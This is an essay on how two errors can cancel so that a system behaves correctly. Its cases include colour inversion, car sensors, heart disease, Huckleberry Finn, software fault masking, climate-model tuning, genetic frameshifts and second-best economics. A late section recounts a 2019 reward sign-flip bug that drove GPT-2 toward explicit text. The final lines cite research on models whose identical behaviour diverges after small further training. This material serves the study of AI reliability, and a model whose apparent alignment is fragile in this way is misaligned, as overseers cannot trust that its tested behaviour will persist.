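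Cummins's own theory doesn't settle the matter. He holds that a representation shares a structure with whatever it represents, as a map does with a city, and that error occurs when the structure fails to match what it was supposed to match. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, objects that almost anything shares a structure with almost anything else if we can choose how to pair their parts. A record of one chess position could stand for any other position on a suitable reading. In the driver's case, two kinds of light produce two different states, and this structure is the same whichever state goes with which light. To say that the driver has them the wrong way round, we need a rule that pairs states with colours, which structure alone doesn't supply.

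### What a state is for

In Ruth Millikan's theory and others like it, the rule comes from history, because what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what natural selection or learning shaped it to do. This replaces actual use in the first premise with proper use, which makes error possible again because a state can fail to perform its function.

Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that produces a state from the consumer that uses it. The producer's job is to supply states that match the world according to the rule the consumer is designed to use. In the honeybee's dance, turning the dance 20 degrees clockwise means the nectar lies 20 degrees further clockwise, so a bee that dances 20 degrees off misrepresents where the nectar is. But if every ancestral dancer had danced with the same offset, and the bees that read the dance had evolved to allow for it, the dance would be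 accurate, because the rule itself would include the offset.

The philosopher Karen Neander argued that what a representation represents depends on the mechanism that produces it, rather than on the consumers that use it. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan would say the frog's visual state represents food, because food is what its consumers need. Neander would say it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual mechanism's function is to respond to such things. If a frog snaps at a thrown pellet, it has misperceived the pellet on Millikan's account but seen it correctly on Neander's.

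The two approaches can also disagree about the driver.

| How the driver came about | If the consumer fixes content | If the producer fixes content |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's ancestors had both swaps, and natural selection preserved them together | Sees red correctly | Sees red correctly |
| An accident before birth crossed the colours, and the driver then learned to brake with them | Sees red correctly | Sees red as green |
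| The driver had normal colours and the right rule until an accident reversed both | Sees red as green | Sees red as green |

In the second case, the driver's braking habit formed around G, and it worked because red lights produced G. For that habit, G means red. But the colour system, which is the producer, evolved to produce G in response to green things, so by that standard it is malfunctioning. Millikan's approach could also support that verdict if the driver has inherited other consumers, such as an inborn taste for red fruit, that evolved to treat R as a sign of red. Her theory gives a single answer only once we specify the consumer.

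All three drivers could be identical today. Cummins objects that theories of this kind get the explanation backwards, because an animal's mental map is useful because it matches the terrain, not the other way round. Another objection involves Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. A copy of the driver formed this way would have no evolutionary or personal history, so neither theory could imply that it saw red correctly or incorrectly. Tye once proposed a different rule for such creatures, under which their states represent whatever normally causes them in their present surroundings. Block replied by imagining Swampman travelling to Inverted Earth, where the normal causes of his states would change but their felt quality apparently wouldn't.

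### When the charge of error holds

The driver's history can make φ a distortion. If the driver had normal colour vision until last year's accident, we can compare G's present role with its earlier one, and the driver now misperceives red on either theory of function.

A consumer without a matching correction can also reveal the distortion, as the driver does by picking unripe tomatoes. Dennett quotes a real case, reported by Geschwind and Fusillo in 1966, of a patient who couldn't name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name. He could still sort colours without error, match them to pictures of objects, and say from memory what colour a named object was. His success at these tasks suggests that the trouble lay between seeing colours and naming them. It would be harder to tell which stage was at fault from only one success and one failure, such as the driver's braking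 and shopping.

An independent standard can also settle whether there is a hidden distortion or just a different internal code. If the maker of the distance sensor says it reports metres, a reading of 21 at 10 metres is wrong, however well the brakes compensate for it. If the maker says it reports raw counts for the software to convert, the same reading is not an error. For colours there may be no such standard. In 1968, Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people with normal colour vision to find the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. It is hard to say what would make one of them right and the others wrong.

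Suppose a driver has no history that favours R for red, every consumer has its own correction, and no outside standard applies. Anyone who still says this driver gets red wrong must add a premise, such as that G represents green by nature, whatever a system does with it, or that red things ought to look a certain way. Nothing in the driver's behaviour supports either premise.

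## Whether a fault that never shows is a malfunction

Suppose the distance sensor's maker says it should report metres, but it reports 2x + 1 because it has the wrong resistor. Suppose also that somebody typed 11 instead of 5 in the braking rule. The car still brakes at 5 metres, as its designers intended. The sensor is defective, but it is harder to say whether the car is malfunctioning.

### Fault, error and failure

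Computer engineers have precise terms for such cases. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three that people often use interchangeably. Its definitions start from a system's *service*, which is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it carries out the system's function.

- A *failure* is an event in which the service departs from correct service.
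- An *error* is a part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

In the car, the resistor and the number 11 are faults, and the reading of 21 at 10 metres is an error. Braking at the wrong distance would be a failure, but the car never does this. Avižienis and colleagues accept that "malfunction" can be used for certain failures, so on their usage this car has no malfunction. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, similarly defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour, judged against the design intent.

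We can call this the service view. Its best argument is that people depend on what a system does, and almost every complex system contains faults. Manufacturers keep finding design faults in processors long after they go on sale, and publish lists of these "errata". If a single fault counted as a malfunction, almost every computer would be malfunctioning, and the word would no longer help anyone decide which ones to repair.

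On the service view, components inside the car can still fail, because each provides a service of its own. At 10 metres the sensor sends the braking software 21 instead of 10, so the sensor has failed although the car hasn't. At 4 metres the braking software receives a reading of 9 and brakes. Its specification calls for braking only at readings below 5, so the software has failed. But a car 4 metres from the one in front should brake, so the same signal is correct service from the car.

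The definition of an error is harder to apply. An error is a state that *may* lead to a failure. If the cancellation is exact and nothing in the car ever changes, the reading of 21 can't lead to one, so strictly it isn't an error and the resistor isn't a fault. To call the resistor a fault, an engineer has to consider what would happen if something changed, such as a garage installing new braking software. Avižienis and colleagues explain that an error may never cause a failure because the system has redundancy, never uses the affected part of its state, or overwrites it in time. They don't mention a second error that cancels the first.

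### Latent faults

Safety engineers can't wait for failures before they count faults. ISO defines a *latent fault* as one that could contribute to a dangerous failure in combination with other, independent faults, and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices within a set time. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a manufacturer of electronic components, adds that a latent fault doesn't make operation unsafe by itself, but can leave the system unable to detect an unsafe condition. This happens, for instance, when the detection circuit has broken. (Some engineers draw the lines differently. Electropedia's *latent fault* (1999) defines the term as a *failure* that stays undetected during normal operation.)

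*Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) describes a power-steering unit with redundant sensors that vote. The unit always detects a sensor that stops, but a drifting sensor seems to work while giving wrong readings, so the other sensors must outvote it. If a second sensor drifts too, the bad sensors outvote the good one and the driver loses control of the car.

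Engineers care about the first drift, even though the steering still works, because leaving it unnoticed makes a complete failure more likely. Suppose a controller and its backup each break down at random about once in a million hours, and either can do the job alone. Over a car's life of 10,000 driving hours, each has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking down. If nobody notices the first breakdown, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000. If the car checks both parts every 100 hours and a garage repairs any that have failed, the car loses both only if they break down within the same 100 hours. The chance of that over the car's life is about 1 in a million.

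Engineers measure such rates in *fit*, or failures per billion hours. The car loses both parts at an average rate of 10 fit without the checks and 0.1 fit with them. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), 10 fit is the entire allowance for dangerous random hardware failures at the strictest safety level. The standard therefore has a separate measure for latent faults. Avižienis and colleagues similarly warn that systems that compensate for errors automatically can keep working while they gradually lose their redundancy.

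Checks that compare parts can also miss errors that the parts share. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If the same cause makes both sensors read 20 °C too low, the system detects no fault because the readings still agree, but the temperature it uses is wrong.

The car with the wrong resistor differs from all of these cases because the resistor is dangerous on its own, whereas a latent fault is harmless until another fault joins it. With the wrong resistor and the correct braking rule, the car would brake only when 2x + 1 fell below 5, at a distance of 2 metres. The second fault makes the car safe, so repairing that fault alone would make the car dangerous. An analysis limited to the effects of further breakdowns would miss this danger.

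Engineers may disagree about what a car should do after a fault, even when they know about the fault and it doesn't affect service. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed how researchers use the term "fail-operational" for systems that keep working despite a fault. Some researchers expect such a system to carry on as normal, while others expect it to keep working only until it reaches a safe state. On the second view, a car with a fault may be unfit to stay on the road even if it still works correctly.

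### Defective parts in a working whole

Philosophers of biology have explained malfunction in terms of the functions of parts. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander base a part's function on its history. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is why animals have hearts today. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help animals survive, so making it isn't a function. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, regardless of what happens to the animal. A manufactured part gets its function from its designer's purpose instead of natural selection.

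The case of a patient on dialysis supports this view. The machine cleans the patient's blood, but nobody concludes that the kidneys have recovered. Medicine needs a way to say that a part has broken down even when something else makes up for it. Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that knowing which part or process is dysfunctional guides both research and treatment, as with the kidney in some inflammatory diseases or the insulation of the nerves in multiple sclerosis.

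On this view, drivers who behave identically can also have different numbers of defects. If last year's accident reversed both a driver's colours and the driver's braking rule, two parts are malfunctioning. A driver who was born with crossed colours and learned to brake with them perhaps has only one malfunctioning part, because the function of learning is to find responses that suit the signals the learner receives, and this driver's learning did that.

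This view is harder to apply to the whole. If one malfunctioning part made a person malfunction, everybody with a blocked pore would be malfunctioning. A defender could say that the whole malfunctions only when it can't perform its own function. A car has such a function because people designed it to carry them safely. The cancelling pair doesn't stop it from doing so, so the defender agrees with the service view about the car. It isn't obvious that a person has any function of this kind.

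In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function in which we find a part's function by choosing a capacity of the whole system and working out what the part contributes to it. This explains how William Harvey, who knew nothing about natural selection, could discover in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood around the body. On this account, both of the driver's stages do useful work, since each contributes to braking at red lights.

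This makes malfunction difficult to explain. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation, so it seems to have no function to fail at. We can say that it doesn't do what most hearts do, but then the standard comes from other hearts. Comparing the driver with other drivers shows that both stages are unusual, but we would need a further reason to call them defective.

Davies (2000) argued in *Malfunctions* that the historical account has the same problem. Its supporters say that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping because it belongs to a kind that natural selection favoured. But natural selection favoured hearts that could pump. If the ability to pump defines the kind, a heart without that ability doesn't belong to it, and so has no function that it fails to perform.

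A supporter can reply that an organ counts as a heart because of its descent, while what hearts are for depends on success. A diseased heart develops from inherited instructions, much as its working ancestors did, so it is still a heart and the standard still applies to it. This reply seems right about ordinary disease, where the organ's origin is clear. It helps less with a severely malformed organ, because we then have to decide how much of the usual structure and development an organ needs to count as a heart.

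### The compensated heart

Doctors regularly treat patients whose bodies make up for a defect. In *aortic stenosis*, the valve through which the heart pumps blood to the body narrows. The heart's main pumping chamber has to squeeze harder to force the same amount of blood through, and over time its wall thickens.

The stress in the wall of the chamber is roughly

stress = P·r / 2h,

where P is the pressure inside, r is the radius of the chamber and h is the thickness of its wall. Suppose the narrow valve raises the peak pressure from 120 to 180 millimetres of mercury, and the wall thickens from 10 to 15 millimetres. Both have grown by half, so the stress is the same as before. The patient may feel well for years. But the match is only partial, because a thick wall is stiffer, fills less easily and needs more oxygen. The patient may first notice the difference on a flight of stairs.

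The philosopher Christopher Boorse would say that this patient has a disease from the start. In 1977 he defined the normal function of a part as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among people of the same sex and age group. He counted as a disease any internal state that reduces a functional ability below its typical efficiency, even if only one part is affected. The narrow valve is therefore a disease by his definition, even if the patient never notices it. This agrees with medical practice, since a cardiologist who hears the valve through a stethoscope will record heart disease and arrange further checks.

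Boorse's definition is least convincing when a defect is common. If most 90-year-olds had stiff, narrow valves, such valves would be normal for that age under his definition, even if they killed many people.

In 1992, Jerome Wakefield added harm as a second requirement. He defined a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*, in which an internal mechanism fails to do what evolution designed it to do and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. He pointed out that surgeons who take a kidney from a healthy donor do not think they are giving the donor a disorder, even though people naturally have two kidneys.

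By this standard, the patient with a narrow valve has a dysfunction but doesn't yet seem to have a disorder. Wakefield could answer that the risk of later heart failure is already a harm. But then the harm requirement would rule out much less, because someone with only one working kidney is also at risk. Alternatively, he could say that the disorder begins with the symptoms, years after the cardiologist diagnosed it.

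The same question arises with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver. Doctors call it "compensated" while the remaining healthy tissue still does enough work to prevent jaundice, internal bleeding and a build-up of fluid. The liver copes because it has spare capacity, not because a second abnormality cancels the first. In the heart, the thick wall counteracts the effect of the faulty valve, and would itself be a problem in somebody with a normal valve.

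Reversals in the human body can also cancel almost exactly. In about 1 person in 10,000, the internal organs form a mirror image of the usual arrangement. The heart points to the right, the liver lies on the left, and the blood vessels are reversed to match. Most of these people live normally, and many learn about the reversal only from a scan. When only the heart is reversed, it often has serious defects as well.

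Wakefield mentioned a reversed heart as an example of something that went wrong in development but is not considered a disorder. Boorse could reach the same verdict without the harm requirement, since each organ does its job as efficiently as usual. The arrangement matters mainly to people who expect the ordinary one, such as a surgeon looking for the appendix. (In some people the same defect in the tiny hairs called cilia that disturbed the layout also causes chest infections. Those people do have a disease, but the reversal is only a sign of it.)

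### Would correct behaviour survive a small change?

Some of these disagreements may seem less important than whether the system will keep working. The reliability view, as we can call it, is that a system is sound if it behaves correctly and would still do so if its situation or its parts were slightly different. This explains why the driver who stopped at a red light only because the engine stalled is not competent.

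Exact cancellation is a hard test for this view because it can be very reliable. By definition, it holds for every input. It may also withstand changes in its parts about as well as an undistorted system does. Suppose the gain of an undistorted distance sensor drifts upwards by 1 per cent, so that it reports 10.1 at 10 metres. If the gain of the distorted sensor also drifts upwards by 1 per cent, from 2 to 2.02, its reading at 10 metres rises to 21.2. Halving this and subtracting 0.5 gives 10.1, so the drift causes the same error in both systems.

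Other pairs are far more delicate. In the hidden instability described earlier, the output should be 1, but an error of 0.1 per cent in the amount the filter subtracts after ten seconds would throw it off by about 22. So some cancellations are fragile and others aren't, depending on the sizes and mechanisms of the distortions involved.

A defender of the reliability view might point out that if a garage repairs the distorted car with standard braking software, the car will brake at 2 metres instead of 5. But a sound car depends on matching parts too. If it were given a sensor that reported 2x + 1, it would also brake at 2 metres. The distorted car is more dangerous because garages stock standard parts and software updates are written for standard sensors. If all spare parts and updates were designed for readings of 2x + 1, the sound car would be more dangerous.

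Reliability therefore depends partly on a system's surroundings. That makes it sensible for a safety engineer to measure, but it also makes unreliability a poor definition of malfunction. A delicate clock that keeps perfect time on a shelf isn't malfunctioning just because a knock would stop it. A driver with two permanent reversals that exactly cancel could be more reliable than an ordinary driver who is often tired, although the reversals may still be defects.

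### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers who write about moral praise discuss a similar case. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft from the owner. His conscience troubles him, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says white, then lets them believe there is smallpox on board so that they will stay away. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong and blames himself for being weak.

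In Huck's own explanation, two errors cancel. He falsely believes he ought to hand Jim over, and he fails to do what he believes he ought to. He would betray Jim if he held the same belief but had a stronger will, or if he knew he should protect Jim but still did the opposite of what he thought right. On this reading, Jim is safe because of two mistakes, and Huck deserves no more credit than the driver whose car stalled at the light, or perhaps the one with swapped colours.

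Nomy Arpaly argued in 2003 that Huck does deserve credit, because people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as good reasons. During the journey Huck talks with Jim, hears about his hopes and fears, and comes to see him as a person like himself. He never concludes that slavery is wrong, but when he has the chance to betray Jim, he can't do it. Arpaly thinks his reluctance is a response to the facts that would make the betrayal wrong.

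We can test the two readings by changing one of Huck's supposed failings. If his will simply reversed his moral beliefs, then teaching him that he ought to protect Jim would make him hand Jim over. That is very hard to believe of the Huck in the novel, who would surely be relieved to hear it. He also isn't just taking the easiest way out, since telling the men the truth would have been easier than keeping up a story about smallpox. It seems more likely that two routes lead from Jim's situation to Huck's action, one through the beliefs he grew up with and one through his sympathy for Jim, and that the sounder one determined what he did. If so, this isn't a case of two errors cancelling.

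A critic of Arpaly can ask how far Huck's sympathy extends. Later in the book, he invents a steamboat accident to explain his late arrival. Asked whether anybody was hurt, he says no, and adds that it killed a black man. He is playing a part for a listener who would find the remark normal, so it may not show what he thinks. But if his concern for Jim doesn't extend to black people he hasn't met, he may be responding to friendship more than to the wrong of slavery. Friendship is also a good reason not to betray someone, but Huck would not have had that reason to protect a stranger on the raft.

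### Part, whole, risk and credit

Much of the disagreement about malfunction comes from using one word for several questions. A part can be defective while the whole does its job, and we can know both of these things without knowing what might go wrong later.

| Case | Is a part defective? | Does the whole do its job? | What could bring trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that reads 2x + 1 and brakes below 11 | Yes, the sensor and the braking rule | Yes | Correcting only one of them |
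| Power steering with one drifting sensor | Yes, the sensor | Yes | A second sensor that drifts |
| Patient with a narrow valve and a thick heart wall | Yes, the valve | Yes, at rest | Exertion, or further narrowing |
| Person with mirror-image organs | Apparently not | Yes | A surgeon who expects the usual layout |

Supporters of the service view and supporters of part functions could accept every entry in the first three rows. The service view already allows a component to fail inside a working system, and a theory of part functions doesn't have to imply that the whole system malfunctions when a part does. Both groups can use the reliability view for the last column.

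Whether an agent deserves credit is a separate question, which arises only for agents that can act for reasons. Credit depends on what led the agent to act, so an agent with a defective belief can still deserve it, and reliable behaviour alone isn't enough. The driver with swapped colours may deserve credit for taking care to avoid accidents, even if they are wrong about both the colour of the light and the rule.

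What makes a part defective is still disputed when its history, its design and the typical case support different answers, as they do for the driver who learned to brake with crossed colours. The car's maker has stated what the sensor should report, so on every view a mechanic who finds the wrong resistor should correct the braking rule before returning the car to the road.

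## How cancelling errors arise and what happens when one of them changes

The car that reads 2x + 1 and brakes below 11 could have acquired its two faults in several ways. The factory might have fitted the wrong resistor and a programmer might have mistyped the braking rule, with the two mistakes matching by chance. An engineer unaware of the wrong resistor might have adjusted the rule on a test track until the car braked at 5 metres. Or the factory and the programmer might both have relied on the same wrong entry in the design files. How cancelling pairs arise affects how common they are, and sometimes how easy they are to repair.

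### Coincidence in software

Software testers assume that bugs rarely hide one another. If they often did, a program could pass its tests with many bugs in place. Under this assumption, called the *coupling effect*, tests that catch every simple fault in a program will also catch most combinations of those faults. Researchers check it by making small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and counting how many the tests catch. Richard Lipton and colleagues, and later Jeff Offutt, found that tests good enough for single changes also caught up to 99 per cent of double changes and 99 per cent of a sample of triple ones, according to *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017).

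Gopinath and colleagues also calculated how often masking should happen. Suppose a program has two steps, g and then h, with a fault in each. On some test input, the fault in g makes it pass the wrong value to h. The second fault masks the first on that input only if the faulty h turns the wrong value into the right output. Let h accept m different values and return one of n outputs. There are then nᵐ possible versions of h, since each of the m values can lead to any of the n outputs. Masking fixes the output for one value and leaves the other m − 1 free, so nᵐ⁻¹ versions mask the error. If every version is equally likely, the chance of masking is

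nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n.

A step that returns a whole number from 1 to 1,000 would hide an earlier error on one test in a thousand, while a step that returns only yes or no would hide it half the time.

That is the chance for a single input, but exact cancellation requires the correct response to every input. If the faulty g still produces all m values, only one of the nᵐ possible versions of h achieves this. The driver has two colours and two actions, so one rule in four compensates for the swapped colours. With ten internal states and ten possible responses, only one rule in ten billion compensates. Exact cancellation could plausibly be a coincidence in a very small system, but hardly in a large one.

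The calculation treats all versions of h as equally likely, but real mistakes produce some versions more often than others. A sorting routine with a bug is probably still a bad sorting routine rather than one that shuffles. Gopinath and colleagues argue that their result still holds when only small edits to the program count as possible faults. They also exclude faults that don't belong to separate steps. In one of their examples, two small edits turn a line of code that swaps two values into one that leaves both where they were. Both edits change the same operation, so no wrong value passes from one faulty step to another.

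In 25 real projects, tests that caught a fault by itself were estimated to still catch it in combination with others more than 99 per cent of the time. An error seems more likely to be removed by a later step that is itself correct, as when a program rounds a number, than by a second error. In another study, an internal error failed to reach the output in one test in ten.

Some mistakes have an obvious counterpart that cancels them. If a program wrongly reverses a sign, a second reversal later on cancels the first completely, and this mistake is easy to make. A programmer who sees a negative number where there should be a positive one may also add the second reversal on purpose, without looking for the first.

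The figures also describe faults before anyone has repaired them. Suppose a program starts with 10,000 pairs of interacting faults, and in 100 of those pairs the two faults mask each other on every test. The programmers find and repair the other 9,900 pairs. Every remaining pair now cancels on the tests, although only 1 per cent did at the start.

### Climate models and the twentieth century

The same kind of selection can happen when scientists adjust a model to fit a known result. The best-studied case comes from climate science.

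*Radiative forcing* is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Greenhouse gases produce positive forcing. Aerosols, small airborne particles such as the sulphates from burning coal, mostly produce negative forcing, but the amount is hard to measure. A model whose sensitivity is too high and whose total forcing is too weak can therefore show the right amount of warming.

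Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared a wide range of models and found that their total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two. Models with higher sensitivity had weaker forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold across the models.

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, explained the pattern with an energy balance that we can write as

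T = S(F − Q).

Here T is the warming so far, F is the total forcing, Q is the heat still flowing into the ocean and S is the warming per watt of forcing. He set T at 0.7 °C and Q at 0.7 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a sensitivity of 2 °C per doubling gives an S of about 0.54. The table compares two imaginary models that match the record with two made by swapping their forcings. Q is the same in all four.

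| Sensitivity (°C per doubling) | Total forcing (W/m²) | Warming so far (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The models in the first two rows agree about the past, but if carbon dioxide doubles and nothing else changes, one will eventually warm by 2 °C and the other by 4 °C.

Knutti found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in a newer set of models, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used in its 2007 report. Differences in forcing therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in sensitivity, but he thought the correlation was unlikely to have appeared by chance. Modellers have to choose how to represent clouds, which data on past forcing to use, and whether to include poorly understood influences. Knutti thought it plausible that they made some of these choices because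 the results fitted the temperature record, though nobody outside a modelling group could know.

Stephen Schwartz and colleagues had argued in 2007 that the close agreement among models gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that the agreement was neither surprising nor a problem. Modellers know how the temperature changed, and this can influence their work, even unintentionally. He proposed treating past warming as information that the models use rather than as a test of them. If the temperature record limits which combinations of sensitivity and forcing are acceptable, one would expect the two to be correlated.

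I think Knutti's reply succeeds as a defence of the modelling, but it concedes much of what Schwartz and colleagues said about the evidence.

If modellers used the record to build a model, the model's match with that record can't count as independent support for it. Knutti pointed out that the case for human influence on the climate rests on patterns across space and time, not just on the global average. Greenhouse gases spread around the world while aerosols stay mostly near their sources, so two errors that cancel in the global average may not cancel in each region.

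Knutti was more worried about effects the models left out. Aerosols also change clouds, but only 7 of the 23 models included even the first of these indirect effects. If the missing effects came to −0.5 watts per square metre, the average sensitivity would have to rise from 3.2 °C to about 5.2 °C for the models to still match the record. He thought it more likely that the total aerosol effect was small. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, concluded that the average model probably underestimated the strength of climate feedbacks over the whole century.

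Some of the tuning later became deliberate and public. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described lowering the sensitivity of the Max Planck Institute's model to match the observed warming. Aerosol forcing also remained uncertain, and in 2021 the IPCC put it between −1.7 and −0.4 watts per square metre. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that sensitivity is about 4.5 °C and that strong aerosol cooling had hidden part of the warming. Other climate scientists dispute this.

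Cleaner air weakens the aerosol cooling but does not change the sensitivity, so errors in the two quantities gradually stop cancelling. Knutti used a large set of runs of a simpler model to test how much their correlation matters. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, but made little difference by 2100, because greenhouse gases then far outweighed aerosols.

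### One bug and two reversed signs

When a single cause produces both errors, they can match without coincidence or selection. In the Roelofs effect, for example, the shifted sense of straight ahead affected the eye and the hand by the same amount. A single bug at OpenAI in 2019 affected two parts of a calculation, but the errors cancelled in only one.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a passage of text in a pleasant tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. From their choices the researchers trained a second model, which gave any continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). GPT-2 then learned to maximise

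R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term penalizes drift from the original model. Without it, GPT-2 could have learned to produce strings of words that scored well but made no sense.

While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so GPT-2 kept writing fluent English while being trained towards the continuations that people liked least. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even after an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when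 training had finished.

It may seem that reversing both terms should still have produced gibberish, since −r plus the penalty rewards drifting away. The published account doesn't include the faulty code. A forum user called Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, offers a plausible reconstruction, in which the bug reversed the penalty and then reversed the whole total. The penalty changed sign twice and came out right, while the score changed sign once and came out wrong:

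R = −(r + penalty) = −r − penalty.

Some invented numbers show the effect. The highest total in each column, in bold, is what the model learns to write.

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Correct total | Whole total reversed | Both reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and pleasant | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Fluent and explicit | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | **1** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

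The cancellation was partial because only one of the two terms passed through both reversals. A grammar check would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who read a few samples for content would have noticed the problem at once. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that, when the signs were correct, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time on the same kind of task.

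Cancelling errors can be easier to repair when they have a common cause. If one faulty piece of code produces both reversals, correcting it removes both. The car's resistor and braking rule, once in place, have to be corrected separately, even if the same wrong entry in the design files explains both.

### Mutations that work only in pairs

In one genetics experiment, researchers separated two cancelling errors and tested each one. In 1961 Francis Crick, Leslie Barnett, Sydney Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin were studying a virus that infects bacteria and needs a certain gene to grow on one bacterial strain. They started with a mutant virus that couldn't grow on that strain and looked for descendants that could.

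Many of these descendants still had the original mutation but had acquired a second one nearby. The researchers then crossed them with normal viruses, so that some of the offspring inherited only the second mutation. Those offspring couldn't grow on the strain either, which showed that each mutation disabled the gene on its own, even though the two together restored it.

The explanation is that cells read a gene in groups of three letters from a fixed starting point. We can imitate this with a sentence of three-letter words:

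| Change | How the cell reads it |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD MAN SAW HIS SON RUN |
| O removed | THE LDM ANS AWH ISS ONR UN |
| X added after SAW | THE OLD MAN SAW XHI SSO NRU N |
| Both | THE LDM ANS AWX HIS SON RUN |

Removing or adding a letter garbles everything after it. If one letter is removed and another is added further along, the reading goes wrong at the missing letter and recovers at the extra one. Three words remain garbled, so the cancellation is partial, and the virus can grow only if the protein tolerates errors in that stretch.

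The researchers collected about eighty such mutations and sorted them into two groups, plus and minus, according to which restored function together. They didn't know which group added letters and which removed them. Two pluses together didn't restore function, and neither did two minuses, but some combinations of three pluses did. This was strong evidence that the code uses groups of three letters, or possibly a multiple of three.

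The second mutations probably arose by chance, but the researchers found them through selection. They grew the viruses on a strain where only those with a working gene could multiply, so they didn't see mutants that lacked a compensating second mutation. Growth on that strain couldn't distinguish a virus with two mutations from one in which the original mutation had reversed, so crosses were needed to tell them apart.

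### Repairs that make things worse

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general account of this problem, the *theory of second best*. An economy reaches its best possible state when it meets a number of conditions, such as prices that reflect costs. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is, in general, no longer desirable, so removing one distortion while another remains can make people worse off.

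Suppose a single company sells all the paint in a country. It can sell Q tonnes at a price of 100 − Q per tonne. Each tonne costs 20 to make and causes 40 of pollution damage to the neighbours, which the company doesn't pay for. Not paying for the damage pushes the company to produce too much, while its monopoly pushes it to produce too little, because it can raise its price by selling less. The net benefit in the table is the paint's value to buyers minus the cost of making it and the pollution damage.

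| Arrangement | Tonnes produced | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 800 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax of 40 | 20 | 600 |
| Competition, pollution tax of 40 | 40 | 800 |

With both distortions, the country happens to produce the ideal amount. Breaking up the monopoly alone destroys the whole benefit, and taxing the pollution alone destroys a quarter of it. Doing both keeps output at the ideal amount and makes that result less dependent on luck. If demand rose so that the price became 120 − Q, the ideal output would be 60 tonnes. Competition with the tax would produce that amount, but the untaxed monopoly would produce only 50.

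Lipsey and Lancaster showed that repairing one error can do harm, not that it always does. Take two errors that simply add up. If they are +3 and −2, the total is 1, and repairing either one makes the total larger in size. If they are +5 and −1, the total is 4, and repairing the larger error leaves a total of −1, which is smaller in size. When two errors have opposite signs, repairing only the smaller one always makes things worse, and repairing only the larger one helps only if it is more than twice the size of the smaller. Errors that cancel exactly are the same size, so repairing either one alone does harm.

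This can mislead someone who repairs a system one part at a time and keeps only the changes that improve its behaviour. A mechanic who replaced the faulty resistor would see the car brake at 11 metres instead of 5, conclude that the new resistor was wrong, and put the old one back.

### The same answers before an update, different answers after it

A system can also lose its good behaviour when nobody is trying to repair anything. Developers often train a language model further after testing it, for example to prepare it for a particular job. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can give the same answer to every question and still respond very differently to the same small piece of further training.

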